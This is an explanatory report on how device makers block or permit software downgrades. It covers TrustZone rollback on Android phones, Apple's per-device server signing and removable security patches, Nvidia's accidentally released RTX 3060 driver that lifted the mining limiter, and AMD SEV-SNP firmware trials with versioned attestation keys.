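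Jonnalagadda (2026) reported in *It's official* that OnePlus left the American and European markets in July 2026 and began to wind down OxygenOS. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *OnePlus sets Android 17 rollout dates, but there's a bigger change coming* that by November the company was dropping OxygenOS entirely and bringing ColorOS 17 to older phones. Owners in those markets who still need a re-release depend on OnePlus for it, even though the company has left.

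### Why makers left old components usable

Phone makers have not always wanted to block old software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, studied a protected area of the processor where small signed programs, called trusted applications, handle tasks such as fingerprint checks, payments and copy protection. The phone stores these programs among its ordinary files and checks their signatures when it loads them. Chen and colleagues replaced current trusted applications with older ones on two Google Nexus phones, a Samsung Galaxy S7 and a Huawei Mate 9, and all four phones accepted the older versions. On one Nexus, an attack that Google had already patched worked again.

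The makers gave three reasons for not blocking the old versions. They said a complete fix would take too many resources, especially for phones already on sale, and an attacker would first need another vulnerability to gain enough access to the phone. They also said users might want to downgrade parts of their system, so the gap could count as a feature.

The second reason is weak, because the protected area exists to keep secrets safe after an attacker has taken over the rest of the phone. The third is stronger. If an owner goes back to an older Android release, its trusted applications must still load, or functions such as payments may fail. *Spill the TeA*, a later study of the same problem by Busch, Mao and Payer, reports that Google left downgrades open on its older phones for this purpose.

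A version counter helps only if the phone's maker raises it. Busch and colleagues collected 35,541 copies of trusted applications from 1,330 releases for 51 phone models by five makers. They found only 190 cases in which a maker had raised an application's security version number, all at Samsung. On 29 of the 51 models, the latest software still accepted old trusted applications with known vulnerabilities. Samsung had told Chen and colleagues that it supported a fix from the Galaxy S8 onwards, but the S8 still accepted vulnerable versions.

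Samsung now raises the numbers regularly on newer models. It told Busch and colleagues that models released after the Galaxy S22 have the protection, but that it cannot make the necessary changes to the older phones they had reported. Google solved the problem from the Pixel 6 onwards by including trusted applications in the signed firmware instead of loading them separately. The problem remains on other phones, and *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the CCC hacker conference, still described it as widespread.

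The study also found that raising the number only for serious security fixes, as Ban recommends, can show attackers which program had a serious hole. Samsung raised the number of a copy-protection program on the Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical hole, but not on the S10, A40 and S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing the releases could see which program had needed the protection and then attack the other models. Busch and colleagues carried out such an attack on the S10. Raising the number regularly on all models reveals less, but it also blocks old versions that had nothing wrong with them.

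## Apple devices: a server decides which versions may be installed

An iPhone can install a version of iOS, its operating system, only if Apple approves that version through a server at the time of installation. Apple can change which versions it approves at any time without altering anything on the phone, whereas game consoles and Android phones store their minimum version on the device.

### How an iPhone gets approval

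Apple's platform security guide of January 2026 describes what happens when an iPhone installs an update:

1. The phone sends a request to Apple's authorisation server. The request contains a digest of each part of the new software, the unique identification number of the phone's main chip, and a random number.
2. The server compares the digests with those of the versions that Apple currently permits. If they don't match, the phone gets no approval.
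3. If they match, the server adds the chip's number to the digests, signs the result and sends it to the phone.
4. Whenever the phone starts, it checks that the signature comes from Apple and that the software and the chip match what Apple signed.

The chip's number makes the approval valid on only one phone, so nobody can copy an old version from a phone that still runs it and start it on another.

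The random number, or nonce, protects against the reuse of an approval on the same phone. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that it helps prevent an attacker from saving the server's response and using it later. If an owner installs iOS 8.0 while Apple permits it and keeps a copy of the approval, that copy still has a genuine signature and the right chip number two years later, when Apple no longer permits 8.0. But the phone produces a new number for each installation and accepts only an approval that matches it, so the saved one fails. *Ticket-based personalization* (Brouwer, Gosnell and colleagues, 2013), a patent granted to Apple, describes how the device generates the number before it enters the mode for installing software, keeps it in protected storage and sends the server only a digest of it.

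Apple argues that a server check protects devices better than a counter does, because a counter records only the updates that the device has seen. In Apple's example, a computer has missed several updates, so its counter still has a minimum of 1, although Apple has reached release 5. With the counter alone, the computer would accept release 2, including all the security holes that Apple has fixed since. The server has the current number and can refuse anything older.

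A list is also more flexible than a minimum, because Apple can refuse one faulty version while permitting those before and after it, and can treat models differently. Apple stopped approving iOS 7.1.2 soon after releasing iOS 8 in September 2014, but made an exception for the iPhone 4, which cannot run iOS 8, according to MacTrast's *Apple Stops Signing iOS 7.1.2, Downgrading from iOS 8 No Longer Possible*. Since every request contains the chip's number, Apple could in principle approve an old version for a single phone whose owner had reported a fault.

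### iOS 8.0.1

Apple released iOS 8.0.1 on Wednesday, 24 September 2014, less than a week after the iPhone 6 and 6 Plus went on sale. The update was meant to fix bugs, such as one that kept some apps from opening the photo library. On the two new models, it disrupted the fingerprint reader and cut the connection to the mobile network, so some owners could not make or receive calls, according to the BBC's *Apple apologises for iOS 8 update bug*. Older models seem to have been unaffected. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Apple offers fix for iPhones affected by iOS 8 problems*, reported that TIME magazine had installed the update on an iPhone 5C without trouble.

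Apple withdrew iOS 8.0.1 in less than an hour, according to the BBC, or just over an hour, according to Telecompaper's *Apple releases iOS 8.0.2 update*. Apple said the update had affected fewer than 40,000 people by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Releases iOS 8.0.2 To Fix Issues Caused By 8.0.1 Update*.

Withdrawing the update did not fix those phones, but Apple told their owners how to go back to iOS 8.0. According to the instructions, which MacDailyNews (2014) reproduced, owners downloaded a file for their model, connected the phone to a computer and installed the old version with iTunes, Apple's program for managing iPhones. They had to save their data on the computer first, because a backup in Apple's online storage would not restore to an earlier version. Apple also warned that the Health app would not work until the next update. Fitzpatrick noted that Apple does not normally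 endorse going back to an earlier version.

Apple released the repaired version, 8.0.2, on Thursday evening, about a day after the faulty 8.0.1 (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Apple fights back*). It also included the bug fixes intended for 8.0.1.

If the phones had blown a fuse at the first start of 8.0.1, as the Switch does when a version requires it, these owners could not have gone back to 8.0. Under Android's method, they could have gone back only until the next restart, and restarting is the first thing many people try when a phone loses its signal. Once 8.0 was blocked, they would have had to wait for 8.0.2 or for a re-release of 8.0 under a higher number. Apple was quick, so they would have lost about a day, but a repair that took a month would have left them without calls for that month.

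Apple might not have blown a fuse for 8.0.1, since the bugs the BBC listed were not security holes. But when a fuse blows at installation or at the first start, the maker has to decide whether to use it before release, without knowing that the update is faulty. With a server, Apple could keep 8.0 on the list while people needed it and remove it afterwards. While both versions were on the list, an attacker with access to a phone could also have installed 8.0, because the request doesn't include who is making it or why.

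Apple usually stops approving old versions quickly. IBTimes UK's *Apple Stops Signing iOS 7.1.2* reported that people could no longer go back from iOS 8 to the more stable iOS 7. The change also affected people who had removed Apple's restrictions from their phones, since nobody had yet found a way to do that on iOS 8. Later, Apple stopped approving iOS 8.1 a few weeks after it released 8.1.1, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple closes iOS 8.1 signing window, eliminating chance to downgrade*. Apple alone decided how long users could try 8.1.1 and still return to 8.1.

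### Small patches that owners can remove

Ducklin (2023), in *Apple silently pulls its latest zero-day update*, explained that Apple makes its full phone updates one-way because it does not want owners to bring back old bugs and use them to escape its restrictions. The return from iOS 8.0.1 was an exception. For years, even an urgent fix for a single bug was one-way. In May 2023 Apple began to issue Rapid Security Responses, small patches for parts such as the Safari browser and WebKit, the software that displays web pages.

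To make these patches removable, Apple moved the parts it might need to patch quickly into separate sealed disk images. Each patch needs its own approval from the server, valid for one device, but the approval for the main system stays the same. The patch comes with an antipatch, which turns the changed files back into the originals. After the patch is removed and the device restarts, it runs the last full update without any patches.

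Apple published the second of these releases, iOS 16.5.1 (a), on 10 July 2023, along with matching patches for iPads and Macs. According to Apple (2023), it closed a hole in WebKit that could let a web page run an attacker's code, and the company knew of a report that attackers might already be exploiting the hole. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls iOS 16.5.1 and macOS 13.4.1 Rapid Security Response Updates* (2023) reported that Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Zoom then began telling some people that their browser was not supported. The likely cause was that the patch had added "(a)" to the version number Safari sends to every website, which some sites could not interpret.

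Apple withdrew the patch within hours. The next day it acknowledged the problem, promised a replacement and explained how to remove the patch through the phone's settings, according to MacRumors' *Apple Planning New Rapid Security Responses for iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2023). Apple released the replacement, 16.5.1 (c), on 12 July, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-day Vulnerability in Apple Products* (2023). Ducklin installed it in under two minutes with one restart.

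For those two days, owners had to choose between working websites and a closed security hole, because removing the patch restored the old version number and reopened the hole in WebKit. Ducklin advised people to keep the patch unless it stopped them from working, and to assume that they could not reinstall it while it was withdrawn. In SANS's *Apple Pulls Rapid Security Response Updates for WebKit Vulnerability* (2023), a newsletter from a security training organisation, Johannes Ullrich called installing the patches a "no-brainer", while Lee Neely pointed out that people with problems could remove them. Keeping the patch was the better choice for most people, since most of the affected services also have their own apps. But someone who needed one of these websites for work could remove the patch, which would not have been possible with a full update.

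Apple used Rapid Security Responses only a few times in 2023 and then stopped, according to Cult of Mac, a news site about the company. It went back to delivering security fixes as full updates.

### Background Security Improvements

The successor, which Apple calls Background Security Improvements, works much the same way. According to Apple's guide, iOS 26.1 was the first version to support it. Apple tested it in January 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tests Background Security Updates in iOS 26.3 and macOS Tahoe 26.3* (2026). The company published the first patch, iOS 26.3.1 (a), on 17 March. That patch closed a WebKit flaw that could have let a malicious website read data from other websites, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple releases first Background Security Improvements patch for iPhone and Mac*. In August 2026 it was still the only release listed in Apple's *Background Security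 Improvements by date*, so there is little experience of how well removal works under the new name.

Devices install the patches automatically unless the owner switches this off, in which case the fixes arrive with the next full update. Every patch includes the ones before it, and the next minor update of the system absorbs them all. An invented example from Apple, in which iOS 16.2 has two patches and iOS 16.3 has three, makes it possible to work out what a removal does:

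| Version on the phone | Version after removal | Fixes that the phone loses |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2 (b) | 16.2 | both patches for 16.2 |
| 16.3 | no patch to remove | none |
| 16.3 (c) | 16.3 | all three patches for 16.3 |

Once the phone has installed 16.3, the owner can no longer remove the two patches for 16.2, because they are now part of the system. An owner can therefore remove a patch only before the next full update, and a fault that goes unnoticed until then becomes as hard to undo as any other fault in the system.

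According to Apple's *Background Security Improvements support*, an owner who removes patch (c) because it is faulty also loses patches (a) and (b). Owners cannot switch off a single fix, although administrators can on some PCs. Apple, however, can remove just the most recent patch from customers' devices through the automatic update system, without waiting for each owner to act.

Apple also has a way to find faults that a start-up test would miss. If an app seems to crash more often because of a patch, Apple adds the app's name to a list that devices regularly check. Each device compares how often that app crashed before and after the patch. If the app has become much less stable, the device offers, at the next crash, to remove all patches. This could catch a fault that appears days later under ordinary use, but it would have missed the fault of July 2023, because Safari did not crash when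 websites rejected it.

An employer that manages its staff's devices can block staff from removing patches. This prevents an employee, or a thief with an unlocked phone, from reopening a security hole, but staff with a faulty patch then depend on the employer or Apple for a fix.

### Macs let the owner overrule the server

Macs with Apple's own processors follow the same rules as iPhones by default, under a setting called Full Security. The owner can choose Reduced Security instead. The Mac then accepts a general signature from Apple that works on any Mac with this setting and never expires, so the Mac can run older versions of macOS. Apple warns that these versions inevitably contain known security flaws and that the setting does not protect against rollback.

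To change the setting, someone has to start a separate recovery system by holding down the power button, which malicious software cannot do, and then prove that they are an authorised user. This resembles the button press that unlocks an Android phone, though Apple's guide does not mention erasing the owner's data. Since macOS 12.0.1, each macOS installation has its own recovery system, which can lower the security of only that installation. An attacker who has taken over an old installation therefore can't use its recovery system to weaken a newer installation on the same machine.

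The Mac stores the chosen setting in a small policy file and also protects this file against rollback. A key inside the Mac signs the file, which contains a number that must match one in protected storage. If an owner changes from Reduced to Full Security, an attacker cannot put the old file back, because its number no longer matches. The owner can still return to Reduced Security through the recovery system, which creates a new file. This is a working example of a ruleset that an authorised person can loosen again without making the old file valid. It works because Apple treats the owner as authorised on the Mac, which it does not do on the iPhone.

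### What the design depends on

Without a connection to Apple's server, an iPhone cannot update or return to an earlier version, and nobody can reinstall the system on a phone that no longer starts. If Apple shut the service down permanently, every iPhone would have to stay on the version it had.

Apple must also keep its signing keys secret, because a thief with the right key could approve any old version for any device. Phones check signatures against a public key in their start-up code, which Apple cannot change after manufacture. A leaked key would defeat fuses too, because the thief could sign old software under a higher number. But a maker that relies on fuses can lock its key away between releases, while Apple's server must use a key for every installation. Apple can presumably limit the danger by giving the server a lesser key and keeping the master key offline.

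iPhone owners must also trust Apple's judgement about which versions to permit. In September 2014 Apple let owners go back from iOS 8.0.1 to 8.0, but in the same month it prevented others from returning to iOS 7, and they could not override its decision. An outsider cannot tell from the version on a phone which versions the owner could go back to, because that depends on Apple's list of permitted versions, which may change the same day.

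The server controls installation but is not involved when a phone starts normally. A phone that already runs an old version can keep running it after Apple stops approving it. A server outage therefore does not disable phones, though it might disable AI chips under proposals that would require them to renew a licence. But Apple cannot use the list to remove a version that is already installed. If it mistakenly released a version whose rules were too loose, it could block further installations within minutes, but phones that already had the version would keep the loose rules until they installed another.

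Every later check in this scheme relies on the chip's permanent start-up code, and no update can fully correct a flaw in that code. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reported such a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips in June 2026.

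## Nvidia's mining limiter: a permissive driver that could not be recalled

In March 2021, Nvidia mistakenly published software that lifted a restriction on a graphics card it had begun selling less than a month earlier. The card was designed to run one kind of program at half speed. Apple would have a similar problem if the rules in a version of iOS turned out to be too loose, because it cannot remove that version from phones that already run it.

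The restriction applied to mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners' computers competed to solve puzzles by trial and error, which graphics chips do well, and the network paid the winners in new coins. A card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of attempts it made per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

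### The limit on the RTX 3060

Nvidia announced the limit on 18 February 2021, a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale. The company's post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explained that the card's driver, the program through which a computer controls the card, would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and it offered miners a separate product that could not send a picture to a screen.

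An RTX 3060 without the limit could make a profit of around $5 a day, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021), an article for the hardware site AnandTech. At the list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days. Halving the mining speed would roughly double that time, or more than double it if the card still used most of the electricity it used at full speed.

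The limit is a simple ruleset, because it restricts what owners may do with a chip that is capable of more. It depends on recognising the forbidden use. Ethereum mining is easy to recognise because it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations, which games and most other programs do not do. Smith had not seen the limiter slow down anything else on the RTX 3060.

Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit. It then gave a more careful statement, published in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that end users could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware stored on the card). Nvidia did not explain the handshake, but the card accepted only drivers and firmware with Nvidia's signature. Nvidia had also encrypted the BIOS on its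 recent cards, which made it hard to read and alter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021), the most likely way round the limit was therefore for a card manufacturer, or someone else in the supply chain, to leak a BIOS without it.

### Driver 470.05

In the second week of March, Nvidia itself published driver 470.05 for software developers and people who test early versions of Windows. On 15 March, technology websites began to report that an RTX 3060 with this driver mined Ethereum at full speed.

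The Japanese site PC Watch first reported a method that required a modified BIOS as well as the driver. The German site HardwareLuxx then found that the driver alone worked better. According to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), HardwareLuxx's card rose from 21.7 MH/s under the limit to more than 41 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 35 MH/s for the driver and a modified BIOS together. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* gave somewhat higher figures, 25 MH/s with the limit and 45 to 50 MH/s without it.

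On 16 March, Nvidia admitted that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". Notebookcheck, citing HardwareLuxx, reported that the limit stayed off only on a computer's main card, and only with a display connected. On any other card, it returned after a few minutes.

Mui's *NVIDIA Removes Driver for Bypassing Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 3060* reported that Nvidia had taken the driver off its website and listed the file as no longer available on its developer pages. By then, copies were already on other sites. One day after the discovery, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that a simple search turned up numerous working downloads.

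The driver mainly helped people who mined on one or two cards at home. It ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Those miners also typically put many cards in one machine, where most of the cards stayed limited. In April Smith judged that the limiter had largely held up.

### Why withdrawing the driver did not restore the limit

According to Smith, the card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. This explanation is simpler and more convincing than Notebookcheck's, which was that the driver had broken the secure handshake. The handshake may have worked exactly as Nvidia designed it, because a check that software is genuine cannot detect that its maker left out a rule. Nvidia's claim that end users could not remove the limiter remained true in a narrow sense, since Nvidia itself had removed it.

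Anti-rollback protection would not have stopped driver 470.05 on the day it came out either, because a new release would have passed any minimum version check. The protection could have helped only afterwards, if Nvidia had published a corrected driver and raised the minimum version on every card already sold, so that those cards refused 470.05.

As far as Nvidia's statements and the press reports show, nothing in those cards blocked the driver. (Nvidia's H100, a later chip for AI, does have rollback protection.) The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith expected that miners could use it indefinitely. Before March, downgrading would have gained them nothing because, as Smith told a reader, every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 contained the limit. Once the permissive version was out, anyone could keep a copy.

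Driver 466.27, which Nvidia released on 29 April, contained an updated limiter. Wccftech pointed out that it would slow the existing cards again only if their owners installed it, which miners had no reason to do. Gamers had a reason to update because the same release prepared their cards for new games such as Resident Evil Village. The corrected limiter therefore reached mostly people who were not mining, and miners could ignore it without penalty.

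Microsoft could pressure Xbox 360 owners to update because they needed the latest software to play online. Nvidia could not do the same to miners who kept the old driver, because mining did not depend on any Nvidia service. An expiry date on all its drivers would eventually have ended the use of 470.05, but it would also have forced every gamer to keep updating, even those whose cards worked well with an older driver. Nvidia would also have had to add the expiry date before it made the mistake.

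Nvidia's engineers evidently needed to run the card without the limit, just as game studios need Nintendo's development consoles, which are exempt from the usual fuse count. Nvidia could have taken the narrower precaution of making the engineers' code work only on its own test cards. This would have taken nothing away from owners, and publishing the code by accident would have done no harm.

### Cards that refuse the old driver

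Nvidia could not correct the cards it had already sold, so it changed the ones it had yet to ship. *Metro Exodus PC Enhanced Edition Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2021), which announced driver 466.27, stated that RTX 3060 products shipped from mid-May 2021 would require that driver. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Could Get GA106-302 GPU Revision* had earlier relayed a report from the Hong Kong site HKEPC, which cited a Taiwanese card manufacturer. According to the report, these cards would contain a revised chip, the GA106-302, which would not work with driver 470.05. The report also said that Nvidia had stopped making the earlier chip and had built further checks into the new one.

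Nvidia did not say how the new cards enforced the requirement. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, offered what he called an educated guess, based on Nvidia's mistake in March and on miners' attempts to get round the limiter:

1. At the factory, Nvidia blows one or two fuses in the chip, which then refuses older versions of the BIOS.
2. The newer BIOS refuses drivers older than 466.27.
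3. The driver recognises Ethereum mining and applies the limit, perhaps with help from the other parts.

Smith compared this arrangement to the security of game consoles. If he was right, the floor in the fuses protected the rule only indirectly, by ensuring a certain BIOS, which in turn ensured a certain driver.

A floor needs its own count because driver version numbers don't always follow release order. Nvidia develops several series of drivers side by side, so 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number. A card that only compared these numbers would have accepted 470.05, the driver Nvidia most wanted to block. The revised cards must have used other information, such as a separate security version number of the kind Ban recommends, or a list of forbidden drivers.

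Nvidia sold the revised cards under the same name and without a new label, so buyers could not tell which version they were getting. The difference could matter even to people who never mined. If driver 466.27 caused problems in a game, the owner of an early card could reinstall the previous driver, but the owner of a revised card had to wait for Nvidia's next release because 466.27 was the oldest driver the card supported.

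On 18 May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had been on sale without a limit since the autumn of 2020, so Nvidia had the new ones labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that an updated BIOS rejected drivers below version 466.71. Nvidia's release notes, as copied by the forum member Bobmitch, gave the minimum version as 466.47.

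Nvidia had only one permissive driver to block on the RTX 3060, so a blocklist with one entry would have been enough. On the other three models, every driver released before the limit was permissive, so requiring a minimum version was the natural choice.

By May 2022, mining software developers had worked around the limiter on almost all of these cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

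### Rules that are too permissive and rules that are too strict

A faulty ruleset update can be too permissive, allowing something the maker meant to forbid, as driver 470.05 did, or too strict, forbidding something the maker meant to allow. If it is too permissive, the maker needs to set the floor, the lowest version the chip will accept, above the faulty version so that nobody can keep using it or return to it. But users need a way back to the earlier version if the update is too strict, so the floor must stay low enough to allow that.

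The same floor has to serve both purposes, and the device cannot detect which kind of mistake has occurred. Suppose ruleset 5 is sound, ruleset 6 is faulty and ruleset 7 corrects the fault. The table compares two simple policies for raising the floor.

| Policy | If ruleset 6 is too strict | If ruleset 6 is too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the floor when a new ruleset first runs | Users cannot return to 5 and must wait for 7 | Users cannot return to 6 once 7 has run |
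| Keep the previous ruleset available for a month | Users can return to 5 at once | Users can return to 6 for a month after installing 7 |

A long trial period therefore prolongs a permissive mistake, although it would have helped owners with many of the faults on phones and consoles. The maker can avoid this by deciding when to raise the floor for each release after learning what is wrong with it. If ruleset 6 is too strict, the maker leaves the floor at 5 until the correction is ready. If it is too permissive, the maker raises the floor to 7 as soon as 7 exists. If an update mistakenly loosens one rule and tightens another, neither choice is right for the whole ruleset.

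Neither policy in the table helps with a device that never installs ruleset 7. This is a minor problem when ruleset 6 is too strict, because the people it restricts will want the correction and install it. When ruleset 6 is too permissive, the people who benefit from the mistake will avoid the correction, as the miners could. The maker then needs a way to control the device without the owner's cooperation, and must build it in before releasing the faulty update.

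The limiter also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a rule is too strict. It slowed the mining of Ethereum Classic, a much smaller cryptocurrency with a nearly identical algorithm. This was too strict if Nvidia meant to limit only Ethereum, as its announcement suggested, but useful if it wanted to keep miners in general away from its gaming cards.

The limit lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia removed it in driver 522.25 without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In PC Gamer's test, an RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic at 103 MH/s after the change, up from 75 MH/s (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

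Nvidia loosened the rule by releasing a new driver with a higher version number. It did not have to lower the minimum allowed version or bring back an old driver, and the ban on older drivers stayed in place. This is the easiest way to correct a rule that is too strict, but it depends on the maker's willingness to issue a new release. Owners who wanted to mine Ethereum Classic at full speed with Nvidia's own software had to wait until the company allowed it.

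## AMD server processors: running an update on trial before committing to it

AMD's server processors can run new firmware on trial for as long as the server's operator likes. AMD limits the danger of a downgrade attack during the trial by having the processor sign its attestation reports with the old version's key until the operator commits to the new firmware.

### Protecting a customer from the cloud operator

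Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers even though many share one server. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among them and can normally read all their memory. If a hospital processes patient records on a rented machine, the cloud company, its staff and anyone who breaks into its systems may therefore be able to read them.

AMD designed SEV-SNP, a feature of its EPYC server processors, so that customers need much less of this trust. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which it keeps from the hypervisor. It also protects the memory against tampering. According to AMD, a virtual machine that reads one of its private memory pages should get either the value it last wrote there or an error, even if the operator has since moved the page to disk or the virtual machine to another server.

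A small security processor inside the chip manages the keys, and its firmware can have vulnerabilities. AMD's security bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that might let an attacker run any code on this processor. The attack requires physical access to the server. AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP protects against such attacks, but it still released fixes in December 2025.

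Customers can't install such a fix themselves, because the company operating the server controls the firmware. SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from that operator, so the attacker in a downgrade attack could be the operator itself. A careful customer therefore asks for an attestation report before sending the virtual machine any secrets. The report shows what the virtual machine contained when it started and which firmware protects it.

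### Why AMD put the version into the key

*Insecure Until Proven Updated*, a 2019 study of the first EPYC processors by Buhren, Werling and Seifert, showed that an operator could forge this report in the first generation of SEV. Flaws in old firmware let the researchers extract secret keys that attestation depended on. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the processors still accepted the old firmware, and the extracted keys remained valid whichever version was running. A dishonest operator could install the old version, extract the keys and use them to forge a report for a machine that offered no protection. Software alone could not fix the processors already in use, because an operator could always reinstall the flawed version.

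According to *TCB versioning*, a page from the vendor enclaive's documentation, SEV and its successor SEV-ES relied on the security processor to report its own version number. SEV-SNP produces the signing key by combining a secret in the chip's fuses with the security version numbers of the parts a customer has to trust. These parts include the processor's microcode and the security processor's boot loader, operating system and SNP firmware. AMD calls the set of version numbers the TCB version, after "trusted computing base". AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) calls the key, which is different for each chip, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK.

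The processor can compute the key for the TCB version it is running and for any lower version, but not for a higher one. A chain of one-way calculations would give this property. Suppose the chip holds a secret *s₃* for version 3, and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The chip calculates the lower secrets as *s₂ = H(s₃)* and *s₁ = H(s₂)*. Version 2 firmware receives only *s₂*, and can compute *s₁* from it but not *s₃*. AMD's name for a related secret, "hashstick", suggests that its processors use such a chain.

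With such keys, an attacker who exploits a security flaw in version 2 can forge reports for versions 1 and 2, but not for version 3. The operator may still be able to install old firmware, but can no longer make it appear to be a newer version.

### AMD's example of a trial

The firmware tracks two version numbers. CurrentVersion is the version now running, and CommittedVersion is the version the operator last committed to. The running firmware is provisional if CommittedVersion is lower than CurrentVersion, and committed if the two are equal. CurrentTcb and CommittedTcb hold the matching security version numbers.

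In AMD's example, a server starts with firmware version 1.51.1 from its flash storage. The hypervisor then begins the trial by loading version 1.51.21 with the DOWNLOAD_FIRMWARE_EX command. It can go back by reloading 1.51.1 with the same command, or commit to the update by sending SNP_COMMIT, which raises CommittedVersion to 1.51.21.

| Situation | CurrentVersion | CommittedVersion | What the operator may load next |
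|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.51.1 | 1.51.1 | a newer version |
| During the trial | 1.51.21 | 1.51.1 | only 1.51.1 |
| After going back | 1.51.1 | 1.51.1 | a newer version |
| After the commit | 1.51.21 | 1.51.21 | a version newer than 1.51.21 |

During the trial, the firmware rejects even newer versions. If 1.51.21 turns out to be faulty and AMD publishes 1.51.22 to correct it, the operator cannot load 1.51.22 directly. The operator can instead return to 1.51.1 and start a trial of 1.51.22 from there, without committing to the faulty version. An operator who wants to skip the trial can set an option that loads and commits the new firmware in one step.

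Customers' virtual machines can keep running throughout. Kalra and Kaplan pointed out in *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM*, a talk from September 2025, that cloud providers want this so that they can install fixes without interrupting their customers. It doesn't work for every update, because each release specifies the oldest version it can replace this way. An operator running anything older must shut SEV-SNP down first.

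Returning to old firmware also requires that the old version can read what the new one has written. The firmware keeps an encrypted record of each virtual machine, with its keys and settings, and a new version may have to convert that record. AMD specifies that converting the record for provisional firmware may fail, leaving the record unchanged, but that converting it back after a return to the committed version always succeeds.

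If the new firmware detects that it can't continue safely, it tries to return to the committed version automatically. If that fails, AMD recommends restarting the server. Some older firmware cannot return automatically, so the administrator has to load the committed version again. Andersen (2026), in *[RFC v1 6/6] crypto/ccp*, proposing a change to Linux, noted that Linux does not keep a copy of the old firmware for this purpose, so the administrator must have one at hand.

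When an update crosses version 1.58.03, the command times out and appears to have failed, even though the new firmware is in place. Andersen's proposed code therefore checks the security processor's status before treating it as unresponsive. The code always starts a trial and leaves the commit to the operator's own software, so each cloud company can decide what to test and for how long.

### No credit for an update that can still be undone

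Provisional firmware works exactly like committed firmware, with one exception: the version used for its keys never exceeds CommittedTcb. To see why, suppose that 1.51.1 has security version number 7 and a known hole, and that 1.51.21 closes the hole and has number 8. (AMD's example doesn't include these numbers.) If provisional firmware could use the key for number 8, a dishonest operator could cheat a customer like this:

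1. The operator loads 1.51.21 on trial.
2. The customer's virtual machine requests a report, and the firmware signs it with the key for number 8.
3. The customer sees that the hole is closed and sends the virtual machine the password to the patient records.
4. The operator reloads 1.51.1 while the virtual machine keeps running, and reads the records through the hole.

Under AMD's rule, the attack fails at step 2, because the firmware signs the report with the key for number 7 and the customer sends nothing. The operator can get a report signed with the key for number 8 only by committing, and the firmware then refuses 1.51.1 at step 4. The operator thus gets no credit for a fix that it can still remove. (Proposed AI chips whose rules can change raise the same problem, if a chip can attest to one state and then revert to another.)

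This rule also disadvantages honest operators. During the trial, the new firmware already protects their customers, but the customers can't prove it, so those who insist on number 8 will avoid the server until the operator commits. This gives the operator a reason to end the trial. Android instead ends the trial by committing automatically at the next restart.

The limit also protects customers' data if the operator returns to older firmware. A virtual machine can request its own key from the firmware, for example to encrypt files. If that key depended on number 8, firmware with number 7 could not compute it, and the files would become unreadable after the return. The firmware therefore rejects requests for keys that depend on a version above the committed one. After a commit, it can still compute the keys for lower versions, so older files remain readable.

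Unlike Android's digest, AMD's attestation report shows a customer that a trial is under way, because it lists both the current and the committed versions. It also records the security version numbers that were current when the virtual machine started, so the customer can tell whether the machine started under older firmware.

These entries can be trusted only if the firmware that fills them in can be trusted. If the flaw in 1.51.1 lets an attacker extract the key for number 7, the attacker can write "committed: 8" into a forged report and sign it with that key. A customer who requires number 8 must check that the key for number 8 signed the report.

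### The version the operator chooses to report

A separate value, ReportedTcb, determines which version's key signs the reports. AMD introduced it because a customer needs a certificate for the key of that chip and that version to check a signature, and a commit changes the key. The operator can commit to number 8 but keep ReportedTcb at 7 until customers have fetched the new certificates. An operator can use ReportedTcb to understate its version, but not to overstate it.

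The specification gives two different reset values for ReportedTcb. According to its general explanation, ReportedTcb starts at CurrentTcb and returns to it when the hypervisor resets it. According to the description of SNP_CONFIG, the command that performs the reset, ReportedTcb returns to CommittedTcb, and the operator may not choose a value higher than that.

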